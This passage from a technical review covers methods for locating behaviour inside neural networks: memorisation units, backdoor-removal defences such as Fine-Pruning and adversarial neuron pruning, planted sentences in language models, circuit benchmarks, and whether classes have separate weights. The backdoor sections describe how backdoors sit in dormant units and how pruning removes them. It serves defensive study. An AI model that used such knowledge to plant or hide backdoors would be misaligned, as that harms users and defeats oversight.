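| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Most of the correctly labelled pictures that the network lost were ambiguous or unusual, or had been mislabelled in the original collection. The network had apparently memorised these too, in the units set aside for that purpose.

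Maini and colleagues built an image network in which the location of a behaviour is known by design. They built it to remove memorisation, but it would also make a good test for localisation methods. A researcher could check whether average activation, activation times gradient or a learned mask correctly identifies the units assigned to each picture.

### Backdoors and quiet units

Backdoors, one of the defects that ReMoS targets, are another kind of planted behaviour. Researchers who study defences know the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor, and can measure how often it works. But the defence itself is given only clean images, which lack the trigger, so it has to find the weights responsible for the backdoor without any examples of the behaviour.

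In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used activations to look for the units responsible for a backdoor. They assumed that a backdoor occupies spare capacity, in units that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. They recorded each unit's average activation in the last convolutional layer, removed the least active units first and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by 4%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

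These results support the assumption, but they locate the backdoors only roughly. The success rate didn't collapse until 68–82% of the layer's units had been removed. Liu and colleagues found that the first units removed were inactive on all inputs, with or without the trigger. A low average activation on clean images doesn't distinguish these units from the ones that carry the backdoor.

The method failed when the planted and ordinary behaviour shared the same units. In a face recogniser of this kind, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% when the backdoor stopped working. In the speech recogniser, lowering the backdoor's success rate to 13% reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Liu and colleagues point out that a ReLU unit can carry information in how strongly it responds as well as in whether it responds. Further training on clean data after the pruning removed most of these backdoors,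 but such training does not show where the fault was.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for a mask over units instead. They minimised

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m, δ),

where L(m) is the loss on clean pictures with the mask m applied. The second term is the highest loss that small changes δ to the units' weights and biases can cause. With α = 0.2, most of the emphasis is on this second term. Wu and Wang included it because they had noticed that such changes make a backdoored network give the attacker's chosen answer even without the trigger. They explain that the changes wake up units that clean pictures leave dormant. Masking those units lowers the worst-case loss, so the search has a reason to remove them.

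The mask was tested on a ResNet-18 with six different backdoors, using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, and compared with Liu and colleagues' combination of pruning and further training.

| Average over six backdoors | No defence | Pruning by activation, then training | Learned mask, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 94.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Success rate of the backdoor | 97.6% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

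The activation-based defence left one backdoor with a success rate of 65% and another with 0.3%. But the methods' results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues prune only one layer, while Wu and Wang prune all of them. In a small digit network, Wu and Wang reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0.43% by removing two units from the second layer. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left it at 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy more. The same behaviour can therefore appear concentrated in a few units in one layer and spread across many in another.

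Wu and Wang also ran their search with the clean loss alone (α = 1). No mask entry came close to zero, and the backdoor kept working throughout. As in SeaM's search, units that stay inactive get no gradient from the loss. Searching by task performance is therefore no better than recording activations at finding a behaviour that never appears in the data. SeaM's size penalty would probably remove the weights of these inactive units, but it would also remove every other unused weight.

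The number of units removed is also a poor guide to how well the method works. In one experiment, Wu and Wang removed 233 of the network's 4,810 units and reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.46%. When they computed the perturbations in ten steps instead of one, the method removed 296 units, but the backdoor still succeeded 31.34% of the time. The stronger perturbations made too many units look suspicious, so the search could no longer pick out the right ones.

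### Sentences written into chosen weights

Backdoor studies measure whether a removal works, but the location of the backdoor is still unknown. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, chose the location themselves. They used language models, in which a feed-forward layer computes

o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ.

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of it. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, after the models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of the weight lists at random and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then asked five methods to find the corresponding neurons:

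- *Activations* multiplies the size of hᵢ by the length of vᵢ and averages over the sentence.
- *Zero-out* removes each neuron in turn and records the rise in loss.
- *Integrated gradients* adds up the slope between zero and the actual activation.
- *Slimming* learns a mask with values that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and penalises their sum.
- *Hard Concrete* learns a mask with values pushed close to 0 or 1.

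The score is recall, the share of the chosen neurons that a method finds. The table gives recall when the researchers trained 0.1% of the weight lists and each method flagged 0.1% of the neurons in every layer.

| Model | Activations | Zero-out | Integrated gradients | Slimming | Hard Concrete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 11.1% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 58.9% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
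| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 7.5% | 14.3% | 13.8% | 35.4% | 47.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 21.6% | 16.5% | 18.0% | 48.3% | 48.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 34.0% | not run | 29.3% | 48.5% | 46.4% | 0.1% |

Chang and colleagues rank the learned masks first and activations last. They suggest that the masks do better because masking evaluates many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. The masks' advantage is large and consistent. It is less certain that activations belong last, because they beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models in the table. When each method could select 0.5% of the neurons, activations scored 59.5% on the larger model and integrated gradients scored 39.6%.

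The design also puts activations at a disadvantage, because the training changes only the weights leading out of a neuron. In the earliest layer affected, every activation is the same as before the training inserted the sentence, and in later layers the activations change only because their inputs do. A method that only recorded activations would have almost nothing to detect. Chang and colleagues' version can detect something because it also includes the length of vᵢ, which the training may increase. Activations also don't reveal the zero weight leading out of h4, because a neuron's activation doesn't depend on its outgoing weights.

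The known answer is also slightly uncertain. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights vᵢ is proportional to its activation hᵢ, so these weights barely change if the neuron stays near zero throughout the sentence. The neuron still counts as a correct answer, although it stores almost nothing. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the chosen weights may not contribute. This probably lowers recall for every method, but it doesn't explain the differences between them.

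They also tested the methods on text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as famous quotations, licence terms and addresses. Nobody knows where a model stores such text, so they removed the selected neurons and counted how many words or word fragments the model still reproduced correctly. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia.

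| Method | Target text, 0.1% removed | Other memorised texts, 0.1% removed | Target text, 0.5% removed | Other memorised texts, 0.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 2.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The ranking by damage to the target text broadly agrees with the ranking by recall, which is some evidence that removal tests can measure location. Integrated gradients do the least harm to other texts, which makes them appear more selective, but they also remove less of the target. When the two methods did about equal damage to the target (29.2 points for Hard Concrete with 0.1% of neurons and 32.3 for integrated gradients with 0.5%), Hard Concrete did slightly less harm to other texts (3.8 against 4.9). On the smaller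 Pythia model, integrated gradients do better in the same comparison.

No method isolated the neurons for a single text. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If the model does share neurons, there is no set used only for one text.

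*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* also planted behaviour (noise and backdoors) in small language models. Most existing removal strategies were either fast or effective, but not both. A new strategy, Balanced Subnet, was the most successful overall.

### Known circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for language models, compared methods that locate connections between parts of a network, such as whole layers or the attention heads that move information between words. A set of such connections is called a circuit. One of the tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, they replace the values on all other connections with those from a similar input that has a different answer. They then compute

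f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative, C is the circuit, N is the complete network and ∅ is the network with every connection replaced. If m is 4 for the complete network, −1 for the empty one and 3 for the circuit, then f = 4/5 = 0.8.

Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarise the results with two measures. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that favour the right answer. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the complete network. A circuit that leaves out connections working against the right answer might reach f = 1.3, which improves its score on the first measure and worsens it on the second. As expected, a mask trained to preserve the network's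 behaviour did better on the second measure than on the first. Methods that used the same kind of replacement values as the benchmark did better than methods that used averages.

Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by training one model to solve the names task with a circuit they had specified. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection in this circuit above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The other columns below give the distance from the complete network's behaviour in ordinary models, where 0 is best.

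| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of recorded activations | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Replacing one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
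| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and learned masks work best. "Attribution" here mostly means using gradients to estimate the effect of a replacement. The method closest to activation-based attribution keeps a connection if the recorded output of one part resembles the input of the next. It was far worse than the gradient methods at reproducing the behaviour of ordinary models, and in Qwen-2.5 it was only moderately better than random. On the known circuit, however, it matched integrated gradients over inputs.

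This disagreement is a good reason to want more tests with known answers, but it is weak evidence by itself. It comes from one small model and one task. Random scores should give 0.5 on average and gave 0.44, so the differences between 0.71, 0.74 and 0.81 could be chance. The low score for replacing connections one at a time is harder to explain by chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effect of replacing one connection may not predict the effect of replacing many.

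*InterpBench* (2024) uses a broader set of 86 small models trained to contain known circuits. On these, a learned mask did substantially worse than ACDC, which removes connections one at a time as long as the output hardly changes. ACDC and integrated gradients were statistically indistinguishable. Integrated gradients may have done better in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark than in Chang and colleagues' tests partly because they started from the activations on a similar input rather than from zero activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, among later entries to that benchmark, combining methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly successful.

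### Planted behaviour may be easier to find

A planted behaviour is probably more compact than one learned in ordinary training. A backdoor only has to connect one pattern to one answer, while recognising cats requires detecting edges, textures and shapes that also help identify other classes. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a sentence was easier to find when it was concentrated in a tenth as many weights. On GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete's recall rose from 29.7% to 47.5%, even though the random baseline was ten times lower.

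Maini and colleagues reported similar results. Networks they trained with ordinary dropout or with fewer connections still memorised over 99% of the mislabelled pictures, but had no designated place for them. Correctly labelled but unusual pictures were harder to locate than mislabelled ones. When they reset any layer and retrained it without the unusual pictures, the network still classified all of those pictures correctly.

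Planted behaviour can be thoroughly mixed with the rest of what a network does, as in the shared-unit backdoors of Liu and colleagues. In general, though, a method's success on planted behaviour is weaker evidence about how it will perform on ordinary classes than its failure is. InterpBench similarly argues that a method that can't find the circuits in its small models is unlikely to work on larger networks. Failure can still mislead, because Chang and colleagues scattered their sentences at random across the weights. A method that favours the layers where training usually stores such information would score worse on their test but might still do well on an ordinary model.

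Several features of the language-model tests don't carry over to convolutional networks. Each neuron in Chang and colleagues' study has its own outgoing weights, while a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in a channel. A class also covers thousands of different pictures, unlike a single memorised sentence. Mueller and colleagues locate connections between large components rather than individual weights, and they take their replacement values from matched inputs. Such inputs are easy to make for text by swapping a name in a sentence, but it is less clear what picture would match a photograph of a cat in everything except the cat.

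Chang and colleagues' test could be adapted to convolutional networks. A researcher could freeze a trained classifier, choose 1% of its filters at random and train only those to recognise a new class, keeping the output weights fixed so that the output layer can't learn the class instead. Training whole filters would change their activations, which would give methods that rely on recorded activations a fairer chance. Every method would have to name the same number of filters, because a set sufficient to recognise the new class would correctly include many old edge detectors as well. Repeating the test with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the filters would show how quickly each method becomes less accurate as the behaviour is spread over more filters.

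Such a network could also help calibrate checks meant for cases without a known answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes, among other checks, counting the selected neurons whose activations have a correlation above 0.7 with those of a neuron outside the selection. If more than about 30% do, the selection may be only one of several that would work equally well. In the four-unit network, this check would flag a search that returned only h2, because h3 has the same activation as h2 on both pictures.

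## Whether a single class has weights of its own

In the tests with planted behaviour, the researchers knew there were relevant weights to find. But ordinary training may not give a class its own weights. A network could recognise cats with the same weights it uses for dogs, ships and trucks. Recordings and searches would still produce a list of "cat" weights, since neither method can show that no separate set exists.

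Two studies that directly tested whether a single class has weights of its own seem to contradict each other. One found weights that only a single class needs, for every class in CIFAR-10, while the other concluded that image classifiers are largely difficult to split by class.

### Masks trained without one class

Csordás and colleagues froze a trained network and learned a mask over its single weights, much as SeaM does, except that chance plays a part in the mask during training. Weight i has an adjustable number lᵢ, and the search keeps the weight with probability

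σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)).

Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to lᵢ ≈ 2.2. To decide whether a weight stays in a particular trial, the computer draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and calculates

sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

The weight stays if sᵢ is above 0.5. With lᵢ = 2.2 and τ = 1, the values U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.3 give sᵢ = 0.94, so the weight stays, while U₁ = 0.01 and U₂ = 0.9 give sᵢ = 0.17, so it is removed in that trial. This procedure is called the *Gumbel-sigmoid*. The temperature τ affects how close sᵢ comes to 0 or 1 but not how often it exceeds 0.5, so τ is set to 1.

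The straight-through estimator supplies the gradients, as in SeaM. The search minimises the error on the target task plus

α · (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N),

which pushes every weight towards removal unless the task pushes back. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. Too small an α would leave superfluous weights and make the classes seem to share more than they do, so Csordás and colleagues raised α on the full task until accuracy began to fall, then lowered it until the masked network had, for example, more than 95% of its original performance.

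The CIFAR-10 experiments used eleven masks per network. A control mask was trained on all ten classes, and each of the others was trained with one class left out, so the search was not rewarded for keeping weights that served only the missing class. The search could have removed a class trivially by deleting the output-layer weights that feed its score. To prevent this, the output layer's mask was fixed to one trained on all ten classes, so any difference had to come from earlier layers.

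In a small network with four convolutional layers, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60%. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell only slightly, possibly because of noise in the sampling of masks. The networks assigned pictures from the missing class to plausible alternatives. They labelled airplanes as birds and ships, whose pictures also tend to have blue backgrounds. They often confused cats with dogs, and removing the weights specific to one improved accuracy on the other.

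The drops in the small network were roughly 30–40% larger with dropout than without it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that dropout makes single units less important to particular classes. The two results are compatible if dropout spreads a class over several interchangeable units that other classes don't use. Removing one of these units would then do little damage, but removing them all at once would do a lot.

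Several checks suggest that the masks reflect the network. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the masks had an average Jaccard index of 0.93, so the search found nearly the same weights each time. When they applied a mask to only half of a network's layers, accuracy fell only a little in almost every case, including the small CIFAR-10 network. If the search had built a new solution, the masked layers should have produced outputs that the unmasked layers couldn't use. In a network that adds two pairs of numbers, they edited the weights so that both sums had to use the same hidden layers, and the masks correctly showed almost complete sharing.

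The drop in accuracy on a missing class has another possible cause. While the search runs without airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so the search favors deleting weights that raise the airplane score on other pictures. If these deletions lower the airplane score in general, the network might label most airplanes "ship" or "bird" even if its last hidden layer still distinguished them. Training a new output layer on the masked network, with airplanes included, would test this. If accuracy on airplanes recovered, the deleted weights had mainly set the level of the airplane score. They would still count as exclusive, because removing them lowers accuracy only on airplanes, but they would not be the network's airplane detectors.

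### Splitting the whole network by class

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They split a classifier into one subnetwork per class and require the subnetworks to have mostly different parts but together reproduce the original's decisions.

They measure agreement where it is hardest to achieve, near the boundary between two classes. The *margin* of an input is the difference between its highest and second-highest class scores. They take the fifth of the test inputs with the smallest margins and compute

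disagreement = (1/|B|) · Σ 1[combined answer ≠ original answer],

where B is this set of inputs. They also compute the Jaccard index for every pair of subnetworks. A network passes if the disagreement is at most 0.1 after an allowance for sampling error, the most similar pair has an index of at most 0.5, and every subnetwork leaves out at least 30% of the original.

Measuring disagreement on the pictures with the smallest margins is stricter than comparing accuracy. Suppose the subnetworks disagree with the original on 300 of the 2,000 smallest-margin pictures in a test set of 10,000, and on no others. The disagreement is 0.15, so the network fails. Yet accuracy over all 10,000 pictures can change by at most three points, and will probably change by less, because the original is often wrong on such pictures and some of the new answers will be right.

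Lee and colleagues make the subnetworks by freezing the weights and learning a mask over whole units for each class. They train the masks partly on artificial inputs very close to a decision boundary. To create these, they alter an input until the network's answer changes, then repeatedly halve the distance between two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. When the subnetworks are combined, the one with the highest score for its own class determines the answer.

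A small version of the language model BERT passed on DBPedia-14, the task of sorting texts into 14 categories. On this task, learned masks were also compared with other ways of choosing half of the network, including ranking units by the mutual information between their activations and the label, and Wanda, a pruning method that combines the size of a weight with recorded activations.

| Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap |
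|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, all units starting equal | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Learned mask, starting values based on weight size | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Ranking by mutual information | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Wanda, whole units | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Wanda, single weights | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The learned mask in the first row preserves the model's decisions far better than the ranking by mutual information, although both remove whole units. The mask has some advantage because it was trained on inputs near the decision boundary, where it is also tested. Lee and colleagues attribute the ranking's high overlap to units that matter to every category. This is plausible, since a unit that helps distinguish many categories carries information about each of them and will rank high for each. Wanda with single weights shows why Lee and colleagues need both conditions, since it preserves the decisions almost perfectly but produces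 14 subnetworks that are nearly the same.

The low overlap in the first row, 0.36, is close to chance, since two random masks that each keep half the units have an expected index of about 0.33. It could mean that each category has its own units, or that many different halves of the model work about equally well and each search found one of them. Changing only the starting values raised the overlap to 0.92, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Running the search twice for the same category would help to decide between the two explanations. If the two masks overlap no more than masks for different categories do, the low overlap is not evidence that each category has its own units.

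Lee and colleagues tried to find a separate subnetwork for each class in ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10, and in DeiT, a transformer-based image classifier. In no setting they tried were the subnetworks both distinct and faithful to the original network's decisions. Masking whole channels kept the subnetworks distinct but changed too many decisions. Masking single weights could preserve more decisions, but the subnetworks then overlapped almost completely. Varying the number of units removed or the starting values did not help. Lee and colleagues conclude that image networks spread the information about a class over features that many classes share.

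This explanation fits the pattern, but two image networks on one dataset are a small sample. A search that fails may also have missed a good mask, as CNNSplitter's did when it searched without grouping the filters. The same BERT model also failed on the four-category AG News task, with a disagreement of 0.21. Whether a network can be split therefore depends on the task as well as the type of network.

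### A few exclusive weights among many shared ones

The two studies can both be right because they tested for different degrees of separation. Csordás and colleagues tested whether a class has any weights that the other classes don't need, while Lee and colleagues tested whether enough of what each class needs is separate from what the others need.

Suppose two classes each need 100 units and share 80 of them. The overlap is 80/120 = 0.67, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. But each class still has 20 units of its own, and deleting those could destroy the network's ability to recognize that class while leaving the other intact. Under this limit, two subnetworks of equal size can share at most two thirds of their units. Even at an overlap of 0.99, each of two million-weight subnetworks would have about 5,000 weights that the other lacks. If some of these carry out a step that a class depends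 on, deleting them is enough to lose the class.

Whether a class appears to have its own weights also depends on the size of the masked parts. When two classes share a channel but use different weights around it, only a mask over individual weights can separate them.

The experiment with missing classes is encouraging for someone who wants to delete a faulty class, but dividing a classifier into independent parts will probably require giving each part its own copy of many shared weights. The small subnetwork that SeaM finds for one class is compatible with both results, since it may consist mostly of weights that other classes also use.

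Csordás and colleagues found that when a network had to add or multiply numbers using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. But the two separate additions described earlier shared very few weights. Sharing thus seemed to depend more on common inputs and outputs than on similar computations. All the classes in an image classifier start from the same pixels but have separate scores, so one would expect them to share weights in the early layers and use separate ones later. Networks too small for their task also tended to share more weights.

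### Separate directions in shared neurons

Masks over weights or units can only find a separation that follows the network's own parts. Suppose that one task depends on a quantity a and another on a quantity b, and that two neurons have the values

n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b.

Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But a = (n₁ + n₂)/2 and b = (n₁ − n₂)/2, so removing one of these two directions instead can eliminate one quantity without changing the other.

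Saha and colleagues tested for this with a measure based on *double dissociation*, a standard of evidence from neuroscience. Two functions are doubly dissociated if damage to one part of the brain impairs only the first and damage to another part impairs only the second. Their index for two tasks is

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ own, Δ₂ own) − max(Δ₁ other, Δ₂ other), 0).

Here "own" is the drop in a task's accuracy after removing the part assigned to it, and "other" is the drop after removing the part assigned to the other task. If removing the first part lowers accuracy by 60 points on the first task and 10 on the second, and removing the second part lowers it by 50 points on the second task and 5 on the first, the index is min(0.6, 0.5) − max(0.1, 0.05) = 0.4. The index is 0 whenever the larger "other" drop is at least as large as the smaller "own" drop.

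The earlier results for two unrelated cognitive tasks in tanh networks used this index: 0.00 for single neurons, 0.37 for perpendicular directions and 0.47 after a general linear change of axes. The assignment of neurons behind the 0.00 relied on how much each one's activity varied in each task:

(variance in task 1 − variance in task 2) / (variance in task 1 + variance in task 2).

Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the index to just 0.08, so the ranking by variance explains only part of the low index. In the softplus networks, that ranking alone gave 0.59.

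Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible change of axes could separate any pair of tasks. In another set of tanh networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, learned axes gave an average index of 0.261. Random axes with the same amount of stretching gave 0.0009, and axes learned from shuffled answers gave 0.010. The method also found little or no separation, as it should, when one task was a version of the other with a delay added, because the two tasks share most of their computation. The best index in that case was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks.

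The experiment on motion and colour also found information that is detectable in recordings but that the network hardly uses. For each of the two, a single direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the strength of the evidence, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

In image networks, Saha and colleagues separated a picture's content from its artistic style, rather than one class from another. Their test set had 100 scenes, each rendered in 100 styles. They looked up each picture's nearest neighbours using only the "style" directions or only the "content" directions. In Swin-Base, a transformer, neighbours found by style were 16.1 times as likely as those found by content to share the picture's style, and those found by content were 5.3 times as likely as those found by style to share its content. When they assigned individual neurons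 to style or content instead, both ratios were close to 1. ConvNeXt and VGG, two families of convolutional networks, followed the same pattern as Swin-Base, but in ResNets the search by style worked poorly.

These image results show that the information is separable, but not that the network's answers depend on it in a separable way, because the researchers did not remove the directions and measure the effect on classification. The results therefore don't establish that "cat" and "dog" have separate directions, and the failure on overlapping cognitive tasks is a reason to doubt that classes that look alike do.

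If classes do separate by direction, the weights can't be divided into a list for each class. Suppose n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b, and the next layer computes 3n₁ + n₂, which equals 4a + 2b. Removing a means replacing this with n₁ − n₂, which equals 2b. This changes both weights but sets neither to zero, so no mask can make the edit. A search over masks would therefore attribute both weights to both tasks.

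### Training that separates the classes

Some researchers change the training so that classes become easier to separate. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, present MODA, which adds three terms to the usual training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + affinity + dispersion + 0.3 × compactness.

The affinity and dispersion terms use *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two pictures activate a layer's units in the same proportions and 0 if no unit responds to both. The affinity term penalises low similarity between pictures of the same class, and the dispersion term penalises high similarity between pictures of different classes. The compactness term penalises the sum of the activations, which encourages each class to use few units. In convolutional layers, MODA averages each channel over all positions before computing these terms.

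After training, the module for a class consists of every unit that fires on at least 90% of that class's training images. This is a simple form of activation-based attribution, but here the training has pushed units not to fire on classes they don't serve.

The results depend heavily on the network and the data. Ngo and colleagues report module sizes and overlaps as shares of all the network's weights, and the last column of the table gives an approximate Jaccard index calculated from their averages.

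| Network and data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, MODA | Weights in a module | Weights shared by two modules | Approximate Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 91.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 90.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.51 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 70.8% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 0.47 |
| ResNet18, 100 random ImageNet classes | 85.6% | 85.3% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 0.98 |
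| ResNet18, 100 dog breeds from ImageNet | 78.2% | 78.5% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 1.00 |

MODA lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points across all 15 combinations of network and dataset. But ResNet18's accuracy fell by 2 to 2.4 points on the two CIFAR datasets, where MODA separated the classes, and barely changed on ImageNet, where it did not. VGG16's ImageNet modules contain 8–9% of the network's weights, but they may still include most of its convolutional weights, which make up only about 11% of the total.

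Fully connected layers also make the comparison with GradSplitter exaggerate how much MODA's training improved the separation of the convolutional layers. On VGG16 and CIFAR-10, GradSplitter's modules had 58.7% of the weights and shared 55.3%, and they were about as accurate as MODA's. But about 56% of this network's weights are in fully connected layers, and GradSplitter selects only convolutional filters, so its modules must share most of those weights whichever filters it selects.

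As expected from the shared pixels, the modules separated in the later layers. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, pairs of modules shared more than 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in the last three.

A simpler change to training has a similar effect in small networks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on five calculations, such as a + b and a², with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. They silenced each weight in turn and measured how much each calculation's output changed. They then computed a score that is higher when the most important weights each mainly affect one calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with it, while the first layer stayed mostly shared among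 the calculations.

A penalty on squared weights had a much weaker effect, probably because it shrinks weights without reducing them to zero. Each calculation had its own outputs, which may have encouraged separation. Shi and colleagues tested no convolutional networks, but the penalty is easy to add to one and, unlike MODA, does not require specifying which classes to separate.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided fully connected layers of a small convolutional classifier into 4, 8 or 16 competing groups of neurons. For each picture, the network keeps only the group with the strongest response and sets the others to zero. One added loss term encourages a clear winner for each picture, and another encourages equal use of all the groups. Neither term uses the class labels.

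On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. The experiment could not have given each class its own neurons, because it had at most 16 groups for 100 classes. Still, the results suggest that sets of related classes are a more natural unit to separate than single classes.

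Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with all the groups active, and switched to a single group only for testing. The groups still specialised, but they depended on each other and did not work well alone.
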